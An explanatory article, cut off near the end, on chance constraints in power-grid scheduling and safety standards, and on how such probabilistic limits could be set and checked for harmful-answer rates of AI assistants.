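# Chance-constrained optimization in power grids and control as a template for AI safety

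## What a chance constraint is

A chance constraint caps the probability that a system will break a stated limit at a small, stated value. A power company might, for example, allow a transmission line to exceed its rated load in at most 1% of cases. The idea comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds formulated the first such problem in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (1958). It involved scheduling heating-oil production when weather and demand are uncertain. Charnes and Cooper set out a general method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959).

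Grid operators and control engineers have since developed methods for choosing such limits, designing to them and checking that a design meets them. Developers of language models face a similar task. An assistant that answers enough requests will sometimes give a harmful answer, so its developer has to decide what rate of harmful answers is too high and show that the assistant stays below it. Whether the engineering methods work for language models depends largely on their assumptions about uncertainty.

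### The general form

The problem is to choose x so as to

minimize cᵀx over x in X, subject to P( f(x, ξ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here x is the decision, a list of numbers under the designer's control, and cᵀx is its cost, the sum of each number times its unit price. The set X contains the choices that meet all the non-random requirements. ξ (xi) stands for the uncertain quantities, which the designer learns only after choosing x. The function f measures how far the system is over its limit, so a positive value is a violation. The violation limit ε is the largest probability of violation the designer will accept. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, a review of the field, write V(x) for the probability that the design x ends in a violation, which shortens the constraint to V(x) ≤ ε. They add that the problem is deterministic. Once x and the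 distribution of ξ are fixed, V(x) is an ordinary number.

For example, a transmission line might have a rating of 100 megawatts (MW). Wind makes the flow vary around its mean, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 MW. If the operator schedules a mean flow of 80 MW, the rating is two standard deviations above the mean, so the flow exceeds it 2.3% of the time, or about 200 hours a year. This schedule would meet a violation limit of 5% but not one of 1%.

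A limit on the average would be much weaker, requiring only that the mean flow stay at or below 100 MW. A mean of 99 MW would satisfy it, even though the line would then exceed its rating 46% of the time. A limit that must always hold would be too strict, because the normal distribution has no largest value and so no mean flow, however low, rules out an overload. Even if the wind could never push the flow more than 40 MW above its mean, the operator would have to schedule 60 MW and leave two fifths of the line's capacity unused to guard against an event that almost never happens. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, describe a chance constraint as a compromise with the strict requirement, which "could be too costly or even impossible" to enforce. However, a chance constraint doesn't limit how severe a violation is, since flows of 101 MW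 and 180 MW each count as one violation.

Real grids have many lines, and f has a component for each. A joint chance constraint limits the probability that at least one line exceeds its rating, while individual constraints limit that probability for each line separately. Individual constraints are easier to handle. If they are tight enough, they also imply a joint constraint, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. For example, if each of ten lines has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding its rating, the chance that at least one does is at most 1%.

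The designer seldom knows V(x) and usually has to estimate it from data, such as a record of past wind or a set of test prompts. The estimate depends on which data happened to turn up, so a second probability is needed, called the confidence and written 1 − β. Suppose a tester draws 300 cases at random and sees no violation. If the true violation probability were 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most 1%. Such a statement, together with its proof, confidence and assumptions, is called a certificate. Here ε is the 1% limit on the system's violation probability, while 1 − β describes the reliability of the test. More testing can raise the confidence or support a claim of a smaller ε, but it doesn't make the line or the assistant safer.

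### Generators, lines and feedback

A grid operator sets how much each generator produces, but cannot choose which lines carry the power, because it spreads over the network according to Kirchhoff's circuit laws. Operators typically reset these outputs every fifteen minutes to an hour, as Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett describe in *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (2012). They compute the cheapest set of outputs that meets forecast demand while keeping every generator within its range and every line within its rating.

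The forecast can fail because demand drifts, a generator or line breaks down, or the wind changes. Until large wind farms were built, operators could treat the forecast as exact, since demand changes little within fifteen minutes. Bienstock and colleagues ran the usual computation on data from the Bonneville Power Administration's grid in the US Pacific Northwest, which has 2,866 lines and 18 wind sources, and let each source vary with a standard deviation of 30% of its mean. Eight lines had an unacceptable chance of overload, including two with a 50% chance. When the researchers added chance constraints with a limit of 1%, the computation took only seconds to produce a schedule without these overloads.

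A transmission line has a rating mainly because current heats it. *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022), a rule from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), defines a line's rating as its maximum transfer capability, computed by a written method that considers the technical limits of the conductor, the related equipment and the wider system. The conductor has to stay below a maximum operating temperature, so the rating falls on a hot day and rises on a cold one. Most equipment can carry a high current for a short time without damage, and operators use separate emergency ratings that specify how much extra current is allowed and for how long.

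An overload is dangerous when it lasts. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and may touch a tree or cause a short circuit. It then trips, or drops out of service, and its power moves to other lines. If several important lines trip, the failure can cascade. But this takes time, possibly minutes. Bienstock and colleagues would ideally limit the fraction of time that each line exceeds its rating, but they use the probability of an overload as a practical substitute. A chance constraint suits power lines well because a rare, short violation usually does no harm. It is less clearly suited to an AI assistant, because one harmful answer can do all its damage at once.

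Between runs of the scheduling computation, the grid corrects itself by feedback control. A feedback controller measures some quantity, compares it with a target and acts to shrink the difference, as cruise control does with a car's speed. On the North American grid the target is a frequency of 60 Hz. When demand rises or wind output drops, the generators slow down slightly and the frequency falls. Governors on some of the generators sense the fall and add power in proportion to it, and a slower control loop then brings the frequency back to 60 Hz within minutes. Each responding generator covers a set share of the shortfall. If the wind farms produce 50 MW less than forecast, a generator with a share of 0.2 produces 10 MW more. The replacement power enters the network at different points from the missing wind power, so the flows on the lines change, and a line can overload even though total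 supply matches demand again. Bienstock and colleagues therefore optimize the shares along with the scheduled outputs, and the decision x contains both.

### A language model as a source of random outputs

A language model takes a user's text, called a prompt, and builds an answer piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from probabilities that it computes from the text so far. Each prompt thus gives a probability distribution over answers. The temperature setting controls how likely the model is to draw less probable pieces. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always take the most probable piece, answers can differ between runs because of how processors batch and parallelize the arithmetic. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 10 prompts, 100 times each,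 all asking for uses of a plastic bottle. Repeated sampling of the same model with the same prompt accounted for 11% of the variance in the originality of the ideas and 34% of the variance in their number. Differences between prompts accounted for 36% and 4%, respectively. These shares are a poor guide to real use, where prompts differ far more than these ten versions of one task.

Refusals vary too. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Another model acted as the judge, which is the person or program that decides whether an output is a violation. It labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Over five runs at temperature 1.0 that differed only in random seed, the label changed for 13–24% of the requests, depending on the model. At temperature zero it still changed for 5–12%, though part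 of that came from inconsistency in the judge. The percentages may not hold for larger models. Even so, one answer to a prompt is weak evidence about the next answer to the same prompt.

Two kinds of randomness are therefore at work: which prompt arrives, and which answer the model samples once it has arrived. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, keep them apart by giving each prompt q an elicitation probability p(q), the probability that a sampled answer to q shows the unwanted behavior. The violation probability of the whole assistant is the average of p(q) over the prompts that users send:

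V = E[ p(q) ], with q drawn from the traffic.

Suppose an assistant answers one billion requests a year. This is a modest number, since ChatGPT's users were sending that many messages in under ten hours by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. With a violation limit of one in a million, the assistant may give an average of a thousand harmful answers a year. Two very different assistants would use up exactly that allowance. For the first, every prompt has the same one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer. For the second, one in a million of the prompts it receives always produces a harmful answer, and the rest never do. Only the second has bad prompts to discover, and anyone who discovers one can get harmful answers at will.

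Limiting one kind of randomness therefore doesn't limit the other. A developer who samples one prompt ten thousand times without a harmful answer learns a lot about that prompt but almost nothing about the others. If the developer instead ensures that no more than one in a million prompts has an elicitation probability above 1%, all the remaining prompts could still be at 1%, and the assistant would then give ten million harmful answers a year. A user who sent one of those prompts a hundred times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Holding p(q) below one in a million for every possible prompt would keep the overall chance of a harmful answer below one in a million, whatever mix of prompts arrived, but this limit would again have to hold without exception, this time over every text that anyone could type. Jones and colleagues note that test sets usually contain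 hundreds to thousands of prompts.

For the assistant, x in the general form consists of the model's trained parameters, instructions and filters, ξ is the prompt and the randomness in sampling, and f is positive when the judge finds a violation. The cost is mostly lost usefulness, such as refusals of harmless requests.

### Why the problem is hard

Geng and Xie separate two difficulties. One is computing V(x) for even a single proposed design. With many uncertain quantities, this means integrating over many dimensions, which is NP-hard. No known algorithm has a running time that stays manageable as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The general fallback is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many values of ξ and counts the violations. As Nemirovski and Shapiro point out, this takes too much computation when the violation limit is small. At a violation probability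 of one in a million, a million draws produce one violation on average. An estimate accurate to within about 10% takes a hundred million draws, and an optimizer needs such an estimate for every design it tries.

The other difficulty is the shape of the set of acceptable designs. Optimization is most reliable when this set is convex, meaning that any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable, because a series of small improvements then leads to the cheapest design. Chance constraints usually make the set nonconvex. For example, suppose two islands have no cable between them, each runs 10 MW short on a different 1% of days, and the violation limit is 1%. Putting 10 MW of backup on either island is acceptable, because only the other island's bad days remain. Splitting the backup evenly covers neither island's shortfall and gives a violation probability of 2%. The optimizer therefore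 has to choose which bad cases to leave uncovered, and the number of possible choices grows very quickly with the number of cases. With a thousand equally likely cases and a limit of 1%, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten to leave uncovered.

Geng and Xie collect formal results showing that chance-constrained optimization is strongly NP-hard, which means that it stays hard even when all the numbers in the problem are small. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an objective value within a fixed multiple of the best possible one, however large the multiple.

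These results describe the worst case, and some useful problems are easier. The best-known example has a single linear constraint and normally distributed uncertainty, and reduces to a convex problem. Bienstock and colleagues put such constraints on each power line in a model of the Polish grid with 2,746 nodes and solved it in 20 seconds on a laptop. Nemirovski and Shapiro call the combination of a computable probability and a convex set a "rare commodity". When a problem lacks either property, they replace the chance constraint with a stricter condition that is easier to check and guarantees the original constraint holds, and accept a somewhat more expensive design.

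A language model has neither advantage. A power engineer can write down how the flow on a line depends on the generators and the wind, but nobody has such an equation for f when ξ is a prompt. The developer therefore generally has to generate the answer and have a judge evaluate it.

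## Setting the limit

A designer who sets a violation limit of 1% must also state what counts as a violation and what the 1% refers to. A line allowed to exceed its rating in 1% of hours can do so for about 88 hours every year, while one allowed to do so in 1% of years can exceed it in one year per century. The designer also has to decide whether the limit applies to each line separately or to the whole grid. Engineers in several industries have written these choices into standards, though the numbers often have little justification.

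### Supply shortages

The best-known limit in power planning concerns shortages, in which the generators can't meet demand and the operator has to cut off some customers. North American planners usually aim for no more than one day of shortage in ten years. To check a plan, they estimate the probability of a shortage on each day of a future year and add these probabilities. The sum, called the loss-of-load expectation, must not exceed 0.1 days a year, which averages to a probability of 0.027% per day.

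The unit is ambiguous. ReliabilityFirst (2008), which oversees grid reliability in part of the eastern United States, required planners to examine at least the peak hour of each working day, or about 255 days a year. A planner who examined all 365 days had to meet the same total of 0.1, and ReliabilityFirst had no criterion for a calculation over all 8,760 hours. "One day in ten years" can also mean either one shortage of any length, which comes to 0.3 hours a year if a typical shortage lasts three hours, or 24 hours of shortage, which comes to 2.4 hours a year. Planners seem to have settled on the figure by convention around the middle of the twentieth century, rather than by weighing the cost of shortages against the cost of more generators.

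A limit on frequency also leaves out how long a shortage lasts and how many customers lose power. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, simulated shortages at different reserve margins (generating capacity above expected peak demand). Shortages occurred once every 2.7 years at a margin of 13.5% and once every ten years at 18.46%. Even at the higher margin, many were extreme in length and size.

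Texas regulators adopted a standard with three criteria on August 29, 2024, the American Public Power Association reported. The Texas Administrative Code now requires a simulation to show an average of at most 0.1 shortages a year. The longest expected shortage must be under 12 hours, with a 1% tolerance for exceeding that length, so the duration limit is itself a chance constraint. The third criterion limits the size of a shortage. According to ERCOT's *Trending Topic Reliability Standard* (2024), the power lost in any hour should be less than the amount the operator can rotate among customers, so that nobody goes without electricity for the whole shortage.

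### Reserves and single failures

Article 157 of the EU's System Operation Guideline (Regulation 2017/1485) sets a minimum for reserves, the capacity that grid operators hold ready to correct imbalances between supply and demand. The reserves that bring the frequency back to normal must cover imbalances at least 99% of the time. Operators check this against historical records that span at least one full year and end no more than six months before the calculation.

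The 99% rule applies separately to shortages and surpluses of power. An imbalance can't be both at once, so the two 1% allowances add up, and the reserves may fall short for up to 2% of the time, or about 175 hours a year. Because the limit is an average over the whole record, all 88 hours in which the reserves may fail to cover a shortage could fall in a single cold week. The same article also requires the reserves to be at least as large as the biggest imbalance that a single failure could cause, however unlikely that failure is.

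Article 153 covers faster reserves, which respond within seconds. In continental Europe these must be able to replace a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, roughly the output of two very large nuclear reactors. Operators there and in the Nordic countries may add a probabilistic calculation to keep the fast reserves from running short more than once in 20 years. *Assumptions and methodology for a probabilistic FCR dimensioning* (2025), published by Italy's energy regulator ARERA, contains the method for continental Europe. Neither article explains how the EU arrived at its number. The limit is probably much stricter for fast reserves because running out of them leaves little time to act, while an operator who runs out of slower reserves can still take other measures.

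The N-1 rule, which most grid operators follow, contains no probability at all. It requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any one component, such as a line or a generator. Suppose two parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, connect a wind farm to a city. If one trips, its power moves to the other, so together they may carry only 100 MW, half their combined rating. (An emergency rating would allow somewhat more for a short time.)

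This rule makes sense when single failures are much more common than double ones. If a grid has 100 lines, each with an independent 0.01% chance of failing in a given hour, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% and the chance of two or more is about 0.005%. But a storm can bring down several lines at once, and the rule treats a line through a forest the same as a short, sheltered one. A developer who requires an assistant to refuse every prompt on a fixed list of known attacks is using a similar rule, which covers the listed prompts but doesn't estimate the chance of failure on any others.

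### Aircraft, electronics and nuclear plants

In US civil aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites this figure in a review of how other industries set limits that AI developers might learn from.

Aviation regulators based the limit for each catastrophic failure on accident records. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they limited the rate of serious accidents from all system failures together to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. They then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and divided the total equally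 among them, which allowed each a rate of 10⁻⁹. A fleet that flies ten million hours a year could therefore have one serious accident a year from system failures and still meet the standard. Testing may not be able to demonstrate a rate as low as 10⁻⁹.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, limits failures in two ways, depending on how often a system has to act. For a system that works continuously, it limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The lowest of its four safety integrity levels allows a rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and the highest allows one between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. For a system that has to act less than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown valve, it limits the probability of failure each time the system has to act. The lowest level allows a probability between 1% and 10%, and the highest allows one between 0.001% and 0.01%. The two scales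 differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year.

Designers pick a level by working backward from a tolerable accident rate. Suppose a tank would overfill once every ten years without protection, and the operator can tolerate one spill in 5,000 years. The shutdown valve may then fail at most once in 500 attempts, or 0.2% of the time, which falls in the second level.

Some regulators set two limits. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures is grossly disproportionate to their benefit. This is the ALARP principle, short for "as low as reasonably practicable".

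Koessler and colleagues found three main ways regulators choose such numbers. Some look at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving. A few, notably in shipping, compare costs and benefits. Most appear to have copied the numbers from other industries or countries, which may be why so many use a limit of one in a million a year for the death of an individual. Regulators agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹, depending on the industry and country. Engineering practice thus offers good methods for stating a limit, but not a number that an AI developer could simply adopt.

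### One limit or many

Suppose each of the 2,866 lines in the Bonneville grid has its own violation limit of 1%. The chance of an overload somewhere on the grid could then be anywhere from 1%, if the lines always overload together, to 100%, if they overload at different times. Individual limits are therefore a poor guide to the safety of the whole grid unless they are very tight.

The operator can hold the joint probability to 5% by choosing individual limits that add up to 5%. An equal split gives each of the 2,866 lines a limit of 0.0017%. This method uses a rule called the union bound. It is safe however the overloads are related, because adding up the probabilities counts a case more than once when several lines overload together, but never misses one. The operator therefore needs no model of which lines tend to overload at the same time.

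A limit of 0.0017% requires a large margin on every line. The 100 MW line from the earlier example can carry a mean flow of 83.6 MW under a 5% limit. Under the stricter limit, the mean flow has to stay 4.14 standard deviations below the rating, at 58.6 MW. This is lower than the mean flow of 60 MW that would rule out every overload if the wind could add at most 40 MW.

How much of this margin is wasted depends on how the overloads coincide. If they were independent, the joint probability would be 4.9%, so the equal split would use nearly all of the 5% allowance. If the same gust of wind overloaded every line at once, the joint probability would be only 0.0017%, and the operator would be enforcing a limit almost 3,000 times stricter than intended. Overloads on real grids overlap a good deal because the same weather affects many lines.

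An equal split also gives most of the allowance to lines that don't need it. In *DC Optimal Power Flow with Joint Chance Constraints*, Peña-Ordieres, Molzahn and colleagues (2019) note that only a few line limits typically affect the cheapest schedule. If only 20 lines ever came near their ratings, each could have a limit of 0.25%, and the line in the example could carry 71.9 MW. But the operator has to know in advance which 20 lines to choose, and even the best split can lead to a more expensive schedule than handling the joint constraint directly. Peña-Ordieres and colleagues therefore developed an algorithm that uses sampled outcomes to work on the joint constraint directly.

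Splitting nevertheless remains the most popular approach because the resulting problem is much easier to solve, according to Geng and Xie (2019) in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part II)*. They also describe a compromise for scheduling which generators to switch on, in which operators can set one joint limit on supply shortages and another on line overloads, since the two have different consequences.

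Regulators sometimes merge limits instead. The US Federal Aviation Administration used to cap the risk from explosive debris, toxic release and blast pressure during a rocket launch at 30 in a million each. In 2016 it replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total stayed about the same, but a launch company with very little toxic risk could now accept more risk from debris.

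### A limit for the assistant

For a language model, the developer first has to choose between limiting the number of dangerous answers and limiting the harm they cause. Answers are easier to count because the developer can inspect them, while an injury may happen months later without the developer knowing. But a limit on answers is harder to justify, because the right limit depends on how often a dangerous answer leads to harm. If the assistant gives a thousand dangerous answers a year, the expected number of serious injuries is 0.1 a year if one answer in ten thousand causes one, and a hundred a year if one in ten does.

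The unit matters even more than for a power line, because the assistant handles so many requests. The table converts four per-request limits into yearly figures for an assistant that answers one billion requests a year. The last column assumes that violations on different requests are independent.

| Limit per request | Expected violations a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
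| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 63% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.01 | 1% |

At a billion requests a year, a limit of one in a million allows about three violations a day. To match the grid planners' one event in ten years, the assistant would need a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ per request. To keep the yearly chance of any violation to 1%, it would need about 10⁻¹¹. The union bound shows that this last limit is sufficient even if violations are related, for example because a faulty update causes thousands of them in one afternoon. The limits have to shrink as traffic grows, so at ten billion requests a year each would have to be ten times lower to give the same yearly result.

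A limit per request can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose a million people each send a thousand requests a year. At a rate of 10⁻⁶ per request, about a thousand harmful answers would go out each year, and an average user would have a 0.1% chance of receiving one. If all thousand went to 10,000 users in a mental health crisis, each of them would have about a 10% chance. Other industries limit the risk to any one person separately from the risk of large accidents. Koessler and colleagues add that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. A developer could likewise set a yearly limit per user, with a lower one for vulnerable groups.

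Like the grid operator, the developer must choose between joint and individual limits. If a joint limit of 10⁻⁶ is split equally among 20 categories of harmful answer, each category gets a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁸. But insults would then have the same limit as instructions for a nerve agent, so separate limits make more sense for categories with very different consequences.

### Capability thresholds and verbal ratings

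For the gravest risks, AI developers mostly set a different kind of limit, called a capability threshold. This is a level of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards, for example when a model can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common approach in developers' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all issued or updated between April and September 2025.

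A capability threshold is easier to test than a risk, but it does not specify ε. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance fully in numbers. The framework describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability for any specific risk. That description would fit a yearly chance of 10% or of one in a million.

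The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, requires somewhat more. Its chapter on the most capable models, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to such models. They must also define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, add a safety margin and proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. However, they may give the estimates in words rather than numbers. The Code's own examples include "moderate" and an "unlikely" probability combined with a "high" impact. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose the acceptable level themselves, although they must set it in advance and so can't relax it just before a release.

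Verbal ratings can't be combined the way probabilities can. Suppose a developer rates each of 20 independent risks as "unlikely". The chance that at least one of them occurs is 18% if "unlikely" means 1%, and 88% if it means 10%. The Code requires the overall risk to be acceptable as well as each separate one, but the overall risk can't be calculated from a list of verbal ratings.

Some developers compare a new model's risk with a baseline, such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that a moving baseline can let the total risk climb unnoticed. If each model may be 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth successor can be 2.6 times as risky as the original, even though every model met the limit. Ziosi and colleagues also found that developers still mostly use capability thresholds,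 and that these are poorly suited to harms that capability tests don't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

### Numbers and politics

Koessler and colleagues propose using a risk threshold, a limit on the probability and severity of harm, to set capability thresholds. For example, suppose a government will accept an added 0.01% chance per year that someone carries out a biological attack. Analysts estimate that ten groups a year would try, and that a model with a certain ability would raise each group's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. Without safeguards, the model would add about a 1% chance per year, a hundred times the limit, so the safeguards can let through at most one attempt in a hundred. With only a capability threshold, the developer would know to add safeguards but not how strong to make them.

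Another reason to use numbers is that a developer who sets a limit before estimating the risk can't decide afterward that any estimate is acceptable. Numbers also let a developer compare different risks and avoid spending heavily on a small one while neglecting a larger one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) adds that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much they will accept.

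The main practical objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the estimates depend heavily on expert judgment. In the biological example, a tenfold error in the number of groups or their chance of success would cause a tenfold error in the required strength of the safeguards. A strict limit also rewards developers for estimating low risks. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and treat risk thresholds as one consideration among several.

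Another objection is that acceptable risk is a political choice that no calculation can settle. It depends on how much people value a life or the interests of future generations, and on how cautious they want to be about poorly understood dangers. Weighing costs against benefits doesn't avoid these judgments. Shipping regulators measured an industry's benefits partly by its revenue, but much of the value of a scientific discovery never appears in a company's accounts. Koessler and colleagues think AI developers may need cost-benefit analysis anyway, because no other industry has comparable benefits and so there is no limit to copy. Ziosi and colleagues consider the method poorly suited to decisions with so much uncertainty and so many harms that are hard to quantify.

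This matters for deciding who should set the limit, but it is a weak reason to leave the limit unstated. A developer who releases a model with "moderate" risk has made the same political choice, and outsiders can't see what level of risk it accepted. The engineering limits also rest on judgment, including the assumption that an aircraft has a hundred possible catastrophic failures. But public bodies adopted most of those limits, sometimes after consulting the people at risk, while AI developers largely choose their own. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limits.

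The objection about unreliable estimates is stronger, but it doesn't apply equally to all violations. If an assistant gives a thousand harmful answers a year, its developer has enough cases to estimate the rate, given a dependable judge. A numerical limit per request or per user is therefore practical today for common harms. There is no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a number can at most help decide where to set a capability threshold.

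## Working from an assumed probability distribution

After choosing a violation limit, an operator must find the schedules that meet it. The simplest way is to assume a probability distribution for the uncertain quantities. If that distribution is normal, the chance constraint becomes an ordinary inequality with no probabilities.

### The normal case

Suppose the flow on a line has a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the line's rating is r. The rating then lies (r − m)/σ standard deviations above the mean. Let z(ε) be the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability ε. The chance of an overload is at most ε exactly when (r − m)/σ is at least z(ε), which rearranges to

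m + z(ε) σ ≤ r.

The value of z is 1.645 for a limit of 5% and 2.326 for a limit of 1%. The line rated at 100 MW, with a standard deviation of 10 MW, can therefore carry a mean flow of 83.6 MW under a 5% limit and 76.7 MW under a 1% limit. The inequality is equivalent to the chance constraint, so a mean flow of 76.7 MW overloads the line in exactly 1% of cases, as long as the flow is normally distributed.

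Strict limits appear to require little extra margin under this assumption. For a limit of one in a million, z is 4.75 and the line can still carry 52.5 MW. This limit is 10,000 times stricter than 1%, but it reduces the flow by only another 24 MW, because the tails of the normal distribution thin out very quickly.

### Scheduling a whole grid

On a real grid the operator influences σ as well as m, because the generators' responses to the wind affect how much each flow varies. Bienstock and colleagues optimize m and σ together.

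Power flow in an alternating-current grid depends on voltages in a nonlinear way, so the first step is to simplify the physics. The usual simplification, called the DC approximation, treats the size of the voltage as fixed everywhere, ignores losses and assumes that the phase angle (the timing of the alternating wave) differs little between neighboring points. The flow on a line is then proportional to the difference between the phase angles at its two ends, and every flow is a weighted sum of the power entering and leaving the grid at each point.

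The output of each wind farm is its forecast plus a random error with a known standard deviation. Bienstock and colleagues take these errors to be normal and independent. They argue that a wind of 10 meters per second travels only about 10 km in a fifteen-minute scheduling period, so short fluctuations at farms farther apart than that are unrelated. Each generator i then covers its share αᵢ of the total wind error Ω:

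output of generator i = scheduled output − αᵢ Ω, where the shares add up to 1.

For example, suppose two wind farms and a gas plant stand at the western end of the 100 MW line, and a city and a second plant stand at the eastern end. The farms' errors are independent, with standard deviations of 20 and 15 MW. Their variances add, so the total error has a standard deviation of √(20² + 15²) = 25 MW. If the western plant covers 60% of any error, the other 40% crosses the line, and the flow has a standard deviation of 10 MW. Raising the western share to 70% reduces this to 7.5 MW, so the line can carry a mean flow of 82.6 MW instead of 76.7 MW under a 1% limit, but the western plant then needs more room to move its output up and down.

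The independence assumption affects the risk of overload. If both farms' errors always rose and fell together, the standard deviation would be 35 MW for their total and 14 MW for the flow. An operator who scheduled 76.7 MW believing the farms were independent would then overload the line 4.8% of the time.

For a line on a grid with many wind farms, the constraint becomes

mean flow + z(ε) √( Σₖ σₖ² aₖ² ) ≤ rating.

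Here σₖ is the standard deviation at farm k, and aₖ is the change in the line's flow for each extra megawatt from that farm, after the generators have responded. The aₖ depend linearly on the shares. The square root is the length of a vector with one component per farm, and a constraint that keeps that length below a linear expression is called a second-order cone constraint. The name comes from the cone formed by points whose height is at least their distance from a vertical axis. The set of acceptable schedules is convex as long as ε is below 50%. The expected fuel cost is also convex, so the whole problem is convex. It is a second-order cone program, and it avoids the nonconvexity that makes chance constraints hard in general.

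Large cases still defeated commercial software. On one version of the Polish grid, with 6,242 cone constraints, one solver ran for almost an hour without finding an acceptable schedule, and another stopped with numerical trouble after 31 seconds. Bienstock and colleagues instead used a cutting-plane algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Drop the cone constraints and find the cheapest schedule without them.
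2. Compute every line's overload probability, which is quick because the flows are normal.
3. For the line with the worst breach, add one linear inequality, a plane tangent to the cone. It rules out the current schedule but no acceptable one.
4. Solve again, and repeat until every line meets its limit.

The method took two rounds and under six seconds on the Pacific Northwest grid, and 13 to 25 rounds on three versions of the Polish grid. It is fast because only a few lines ever need an added inequality.

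### What the schedules achieve

The Pacific Northwest grid has 2,209 nodes, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. A 1% limit removed the overload risk that standard scheduling had left on eight of the grid's lines. Bienstock, Chertkov and Bent (2014), in *Chance-constrained OPF*, reported that in another run on the same grid, keeping every line within its rating at least 98% of the time raised the cost by 0.7%, from 235,603 to 237,297.

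A standard test grid with 118 nodes shows why the ordinary method fails. Four wind farms supplied 5% of demand on average, and the ordinary schedule kept every line safely within its rating when the wind matched the forecast. When the output of each farm varied with a standard deviation of 30% of its mean, five lines each exceeded their ratings at least 8% of the time. Adjusting the generators nearest the overloaded lines does not generally solve the problem, because the best generators to adjust are often far away.

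Chance-constrained scheduling can save a lot of money when the alternative is to turn wind farms down. On a 39-node grid, the chance-constrained schedule could take 30% of its power from wind. With ordinary scheduling, Bienstock and colleagues had to cut that share to 5% to bring overloads down to an acceptable level, even with a 10% buffer on the line limits. The ordinary schedule then cost almost five times as much, though they treated wind power as free.

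All of these results depend on the assumed distribution, so the researchers also tested schedules against wind that didn't follow it. They designed schedules for the Pacific Northwest grid that limited each line's overload probability to 2.27% (two standard deviations), then drew 10,000 samples from each of several other distributions. The worst line exceeded its rating 4.6% of the time under a very lopsided distribution and 3.0% under a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal. Under some other fat-tailed distributions, the rate was below 2.27%. Errors in the forecast had a larger effect. With a 25% error in the standard deviation, the worst line's overload probability stayed below 6%, but a 25% error in the mean raised it to as much as 15%.

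These results are reassuring for a limit of about 2%, but not for a much stricter one. A Laplace variable exceeds two standard deviations about 1.3 times as often as a normal variable with the same standard deviation, but it exceeds 4.75 standard deviations about 600 times as often. If a schedule assumed a normal distribution and was designed for one overload in a million cases, it would produce about 600 if the true distribution were Laplace.

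Roald, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Curtailment and Reserves from Wind*, call normality a relatively strong assumption. They suggest that the central limit theorem might justify it on grids with many wind farms, since the sum of many small independent errors is close to normal. But the normal approximation is least accurate far out in the tails, and the theorem doesn't justify it when the errors share a cause. In *Optimal Power Flow with Weighted Chance Constraints and General Policies*, Roald, Misra and colleagues (2015) point out that assuming a proportional response from generators is also not always realistic when the wind is far from its forecast, because operators then start additional reserves by hand.

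### Dropping the normal assumption

Suppose the operator trusts the mean and the standard deviation but nothing else about the distribution. Cantelli's inequality then limits the chance that the flow is at least t above its mean:

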